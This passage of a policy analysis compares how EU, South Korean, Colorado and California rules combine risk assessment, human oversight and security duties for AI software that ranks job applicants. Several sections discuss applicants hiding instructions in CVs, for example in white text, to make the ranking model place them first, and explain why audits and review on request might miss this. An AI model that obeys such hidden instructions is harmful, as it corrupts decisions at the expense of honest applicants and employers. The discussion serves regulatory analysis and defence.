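The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) describes the proposal, which could change several of the duties above. The Commission's original version, from November 2025, would create a single entry point for reporting cybersecurity and data incidents under several laws. It would also extend the GDPR reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours and limit reports to breaches that are likely to pose a high risk. A single entry point would save the hospital in the example a lot of work. The higher threshold is harder to defend,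 because the authority would no longer learn about many smaller breaches that might reveal a pattern.

*Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry finds the simplification too slow, while digital rights groups think it goes too far. In November, a coalition that includes the French human rights organisation LDH urged lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for the sake of simplification, in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study predicting that the proposal will weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers have used requests for their own data to defend their rights at work, and a rejected applicant who suspects a biased ranking may depend on the same right to request data.

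## How do South Korea, Colorado and California combine the duties?

South Korea comes closest to the EU's design. Its AI Basic Act lists risk management and human supervision together, but the list doesn't include cybersecurity. Colorado repealed a broad law on high-risk AI before it took effect, and its new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting them ask for human review. California covers risk, security and human involvement, but in three separate procedures.

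| | South Korea | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Risk management for high-impact AI | None; developers disclose known risks | For high-risk uses of personal data |
| Human oversight | Supervision of high-impact AI | Review on request after an adverse decision | Opt-out or appeal, with exceptions, if no person is properly involved in the decision |
| Security | Not in the list for high-impact AI | None | Yearly audit for certain businesses |
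| Who has the duties | Companies that provide AI, or products and services that use it | Developers and deployers, with different duties | Mainly the business that uses the data |
| Link between the duties | One list for the same company | Developers' instructions cover monitoring and human review | Some automated decisions trigger a risk assessment |
| Start | 22 January 2026, with no fines for at least a year | 1 January 2027 | In stages from 1 January 2026 |

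### South Korea: one list without security

The main duties in the AI Basic Act apply to "high-impact" AI, and a company must check before launch whether its system qualifies. Lee Keun-woo (2026), in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, explains the two-step test in the science ministry's guidelines. The system must serve a listed area, such as hiring, lending or health care, and its effects must be serious enough. Seriousness depends on how far a harm reaches, how often it occurs, what a malfunction would cause and how much people actually intervene. A tool that corrects typing errors in CVs would probably fail this second step, while one that ranks applicants would probably pass and count as high-impact, because the ranking in effect decides who drops out.

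Human involvement therefore affects the classification, whereas under the EU's draft guidelines it does not. But Lee doubts that a person's name on the approval form would keep the software out of the high-impact class if the recruiter simply copies the ranking. A screen with only an approve button could even count against the company, because it leaves a record that the review was a formality.

Chambers and Partners' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* sets out the duties in Article 34. A company that provides high-impact AI must:

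- operate risk management measures;
- be able to explain the results, the main criteria behind them and the training data in outline, as far as technically feasible;
- operate measures to protect users;
- have people manage and supervise the AI;
- keep documents that confirm what it did to ensure safety and reliability;
- do anything else necessary for safety and reliability that the responsible committee decides.

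Companies must also "make efforts" to assess the effect on human rights in advance, which is much weaker than a duty to do it.

A vendor of CV-ranking software that wrote an excellent risk plan but gave nobody the means to supervise the ranking would still fail one item on this list. However, the list doesn't specify how the items relate. Unlike the EU's connecting clauses, it doesn't require more supervision for greater risks or make the vendor consider how a measure against one risk affects the rest of the system.

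South Korea's list of duties doesn't mention attacks. The vendor of hiring software should still address instructions hidden in CVs as part of risk management. The duty to protect users is less helpful here because it isn't clear that applicants count as users of the software. The committee could add a security duty under the last item on the list.

Some South Korean legislators want to add security requirements to the AI Basic Act. Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, counted nine amending bills between 22 June and 3 August. The sponsors of one argue that the Act has only general rules on high-impact AI and too little on responding to cyber threats. Another would make companies define an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the security risks of connecting it to outside systems. For example, the vendor of an AI hiring agent would have to decide before launch whether the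 agent may send rejections by itself. The amendments that took effect on 21 July concern other matters, including the use of AI by public bodies and support for vulnerable groups, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

### Very large models in South Korea

Article 32 sets separate safety duties for very large models. The ministry's notice on the decree that implements the Act sets the threshold at 10²⁶ or more floating-point operations (basic calculations) during training, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Developers of such models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's lifecycle. They must also have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents and report the results to the science minister, as ECIPE's *Korea's New AI Law* explains.

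A vendor that trained a small ranking model with 10²⁰ operations would be a million times below the threshold. If it built its product on another company's very large model, that company would have the Article 32 duties and the vendor would have the Article 34 duties. Article 34 does not expressly require incident response, so if an intruder poisoned the vendor's own hiring data, any duty to respond would have to come from the vendor's general risk management duties.

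### Does the South Korean employer have to supervise?

The Act places duties on AI developers and on companies that use someone else's AI to provide a product or service. The second group differs from the EU's deployers. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, notes that a company doesn't fall into this group merely because its staff use AI for internal work, such as summarising documents.

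That leaves the employer's position unclear, because an employer that ranks applicants offers them jobs rather than AI. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) reports that the lawyer Kang Ji-won raised the same problem about lending at a seminar on 16 November. A bank that assesses loan applications with its own AI could argue that it has neither a developer's duties nor those of a company that uses AI in a service, because it provides loans and the AI stays inside the company. Kang wanted the law to rule out this argument. Lee Keun-woo assumes the law has a wider reach, and gives the example of a car parts manufacturer whose recruitment AI falls within the hiring area.

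Under the narrow reading, the vendor would have to ensure human supervision, but the recruiter's employer would have no duty under the Act, even though the recruiter is the person who can supervise the ranking. The wider reading is therefore more sensible, though the word "provide" makes it hard to be sure.

The South Korean government has promised at least a year without investigations or fines, although Lee Keun-woo stresses that the duties already apply. Lee also advises companies that buy AI to secure a contractual right to the developer's classification and the supporting documents, because they may have to prove that the developer met its own duties.

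### Colorado: the law that never took effect

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was closer to the EU's approach than its replacement is. It would have required risk management programmes, impact assessments and reasonable care, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026). The assessments would have been annual, so an employer could not have kept relying on one from the year it bought the software.

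The Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May, the governor signed a law that replaced the Act. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the new law, called the old one "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

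The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of care. It also contains no duty to make a system secure, and it mentions cybersecurity only in exceptions, such as one that lets companies withhold information if disclosing it would compromise a security programme the law requires.

The new law covers technology that "materially influences" a decision about, among other things, a job. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. CV-ranking software fits this definition even if a recruiter makes the final choice. From 1 January 2027, the vendor must give employers:

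- a statement of the intended uses and of known harmful or inappropriate ones;
- the categories of training data, as far as it knows them;
- the known limitations and risks;
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review;
- notice of updates that materially affect the system.

The employer must tell applicants that it uses the software. If the software influences a rejection, the employer has 30 days from the rejection to describe the software's role and explain the applicant's rights. These include correcting wrong personal data and obtaining "meaningful human review", but the employer must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

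### A strong definition of review, but only on request

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the overseer be able to disregard the output. Colorado's definition of human review is stricter in this respect, because the reviewer must not default to the output. The reviewer must also have training and the authority to change the decision, look at the available primary evidence, and understand the main factors behind the output. A recruiter who glanced at the score and confirmed it would not have carried out a meaningful review.

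But the review starts only when a rejected applicant asks for it. Suppose an employer rejects 9,000 of 10,000 applicants, 200 of them wrongly, and 3% of both the rightly and the wrongly rejected ask for a review. The recruiter would review 270 cases, including about six of the 200 errors. If the recruiter corrected half of those six, three of the 200 would get an interview. Wrongly rejected applicants may be more likely to ask, but even if 10% of them did, the recruiter would see only 20 of the errors. The right can help an individual who uses it, but it is a poor way to find faults in the software.

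Review at an applicant's request works even less well against instructions hidden in a CV. An applicant who uses hidden text to trick the model into ranking them first has no reason to complain. The honest applicant in 21st place may ask for a review, but the recruiter would then reread the honest CV, find nothing wrong with it and perhaps never open the one with the hidden instruction.

The vendor has no duty to test for such tricks. It must disclose *known* limitations and risks, so it has to tell employers if it discovers that its model obeys hidden instructions, but it may have nothing to disclose if it never looks. This gives vendors a reason not to test. The draft rules of August 2026, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), do not appear to remove this incentive. They would require vendors to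 give employers accurate expectations, but again about known limitations and risks. Under the EU's Article 9, the vendor must also look for reasonably foreseeable risks.

### What happens in Colorado if one duty fails?

Each duty is largely independent of the others. A vendor that gives an employer complete documentation has met its documentation duty even if the employer ignores it. An employer that refuses a review without good reason breaks the law, however well its software ranks applicants.

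Only the Attorney General can enforce the law. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026), the penalty is up to $20,000 per violation. If an employer failed to send 380 rejected applicants the required explanation, and each failure counted as a separate violation, the maximum would be $7.6 million. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to correct a violation first, if the Attorney General thinks correction is possible. Companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly have no right to this period.

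Complying with the new law is no defence against a discrimination claim. An employer could send every notice, grant every review and still lose in court because the software marked down disabled applicants. The court would divide the fault between vendor and employer, and neither can use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives both a reason to assess risks that the new law no longer requires them to assess, but a weaker reason than a legal duty, since few rejected applicants will know enough to sue.

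The Attorney General revised the August draft rules on 6 October and took comments until 26 October, but does not appear to have published final rules by early December. Ogletree Deakins (2026) notes that the August draft would strengthen the reviewer's independence and power to override a rejection. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties, or for a grace period or staged dates. The Attorney General's office has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and the Chamber objects that this statement is not binding. Davis Polk treats the January start as conditional on the rules being ready, although the law sets the date without that condition.

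### California: three procedures

California's rules are part of its consumer privacy law. The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted them in July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to its *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. One package contains all three procedures, but a business may have to carry out one without the others.

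| Procedure | What triggers it | What the business does | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | High-risk use of personal data | Analyses and documents the risks before a new use | From 2026 |
| Cybersecurity audit | Being one of the businesses that the audit rules cover | Has an independent audit every year and certifies it to the agency | In stages, up to 2030 |
| Automated decisions | A significant decision without human involvement | Gives notice and access to information, and offers an opt-out or an appeal | From 1 January 2027 |

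California's rules apply only to businesses that its privacy law covers. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists three thresholds, and a business is covered if it meets any of them: yearly revenue of about $28 million, personal data on 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal data. A firm with 60 employees and $9 million in revenue could therefore rank applicants without following any of the three procedures, provided it meets neither of the other thresholds. Colorado's law has no such thresholds and also covers non-profit organisations.

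### When human involvement takes a decision outside the rules

California's rules on automated decisions apply only if technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, involvement counts only if the reviewer meets three conditions:

1. The reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output.
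2. The reviewer analyses the output and any other relevant information.
3. The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A recruiter who opens only the top 20 of 400 CVs may meet all three conditions for those 20 but not for the other 380. Unless someone properly reviews the rest, the software has arguably decided those 380 cases, as under the GDPR, so California's rules apply to them.

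This gives employers an incentive to provide good oversight, because a proper review exempts them from the notice and appeal requirements. But the test covers only what the reviewer knows and does, so recruiters could meet all three conditions and still miss 80% of the software's mistakes.

The incentive also has a side effect on risk assessments. Using automated technology for a significant decision is one of the triggers for an assessment, so an employer whose recruiters are sufficiently involved avoids that trigger, though others may still apply. In the EU, by contrast, the vendor needs both the risk assessment and the oversight.

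### An exception for software that works

Employers covered by the rules normally have to let applicants opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they don't have to offer either option if they use the software only to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. They must still give notice and access.

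Under this exception, accuracy can replace human oversight, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't allow. The exception makes some sense for a typing test, where a person would add little to the result. It is riskier for CVs, because the employer is the first to judge whether its own software works, and rejected applicants who can't appeal are less likely to find out if it doesn't.

An employer could lose this exception because of hidden text. If any applicant can control the ranking by adding one sentence in white letters, the software hardly works for the purpose of assessing ability. The employer would then have to offer an opt-out or appeal because of a security weakness, even though no clause expressly connects that duty to security.

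The security audit may not reveal the weakness. Auditors working under a privacy law will probably concentrate on whether outsiders can obtain or tamper with personal data, and an applicant can manipulate a CV without breaking into anything. The risk assessment is more likely to help, provided that the assessor considers manipulated CVs as well as leaks. If the auditor and the assessor never talk, the employer could have a clean audit and a complete risk assessment but still use software that follows instructions in applicants' CVs.

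Complying with one procedure does not excuse a failure in another. An employer with excellent security would still break the rules if it owed applicants an appeal and offered none. Offering generous appeals would not exempt an employer from an audit if it met the threshold.

### One regime or several?

Hidden text in a CV is easy to miss when each duty has its own procedure. A Californian auditor may look for stolen data, and a reviewer in Colorado looks again at one rejected CV, but neither has to check whether the whole ranking is reliable. A combined regime such as the EU AI Act makes one company responsible for that. The vendor has to identify hidden text as a risk, make the software resist it and enable the recruiter to notice any that gets through. If the vendor neglects one of these duties, an authority can cite that failure.

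South Korea's experience suggests that putting the duties in one list isn't enough to close the gaps between them. The Act has no express security duty for high-impact AI, and it may not apply to the employer who controls the recruiter's time. A combined law must include all the duties and apply to everyone who has to carry them out if it is to close those gaps.

Keeping the procedures separate has practical advantages. They can start at different times, so California can apply its rules on automated decisions in January 2027 without waiting for the last businesses to begin their audits. The EU's 16-month postponement, by contrast, covered all its requirements for hiring software, including the override function, which a vendor could have built without waiting for any standard. Separate procedures can also cover more systems. An AI law covers only the AI system, in this case the ranking software,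 while a company-wide security audit also covers the payroll database and customer records.

Narrow duties are also easier to enforce. An authority can check in minutes whether an employer sent an explanation within 30 days, but it may need months to judge whether a residual risk was acceptable. An authority with few staff might therefore protect more applicants by enforcing narrow duties, even though rules on residual risk address the more serious problem.

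Colorado's broad 2024 law never took effect, but this is weak evidence against combining duties, because a lawsuit and complaints about the burden can defeat a law of any structure. A challenge by the AI company xAI could still delay the narrower replacement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It is also too early to judge the combined duties by their results, because South Korea has suspended its fines and the rules on automated decisions in Colorado and California have not begun to apply.

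California and Colorado could get much of the benefit of a combined regime while keeping their separate procedures and dates. California could require auditors to report any weakness they find in a ranking tool to whoever writes the risk assessment. Colorado could require vendors to disclose reasonably foreseeable risks as well as known ones, so that they would no longer benefit from not looking for risks.
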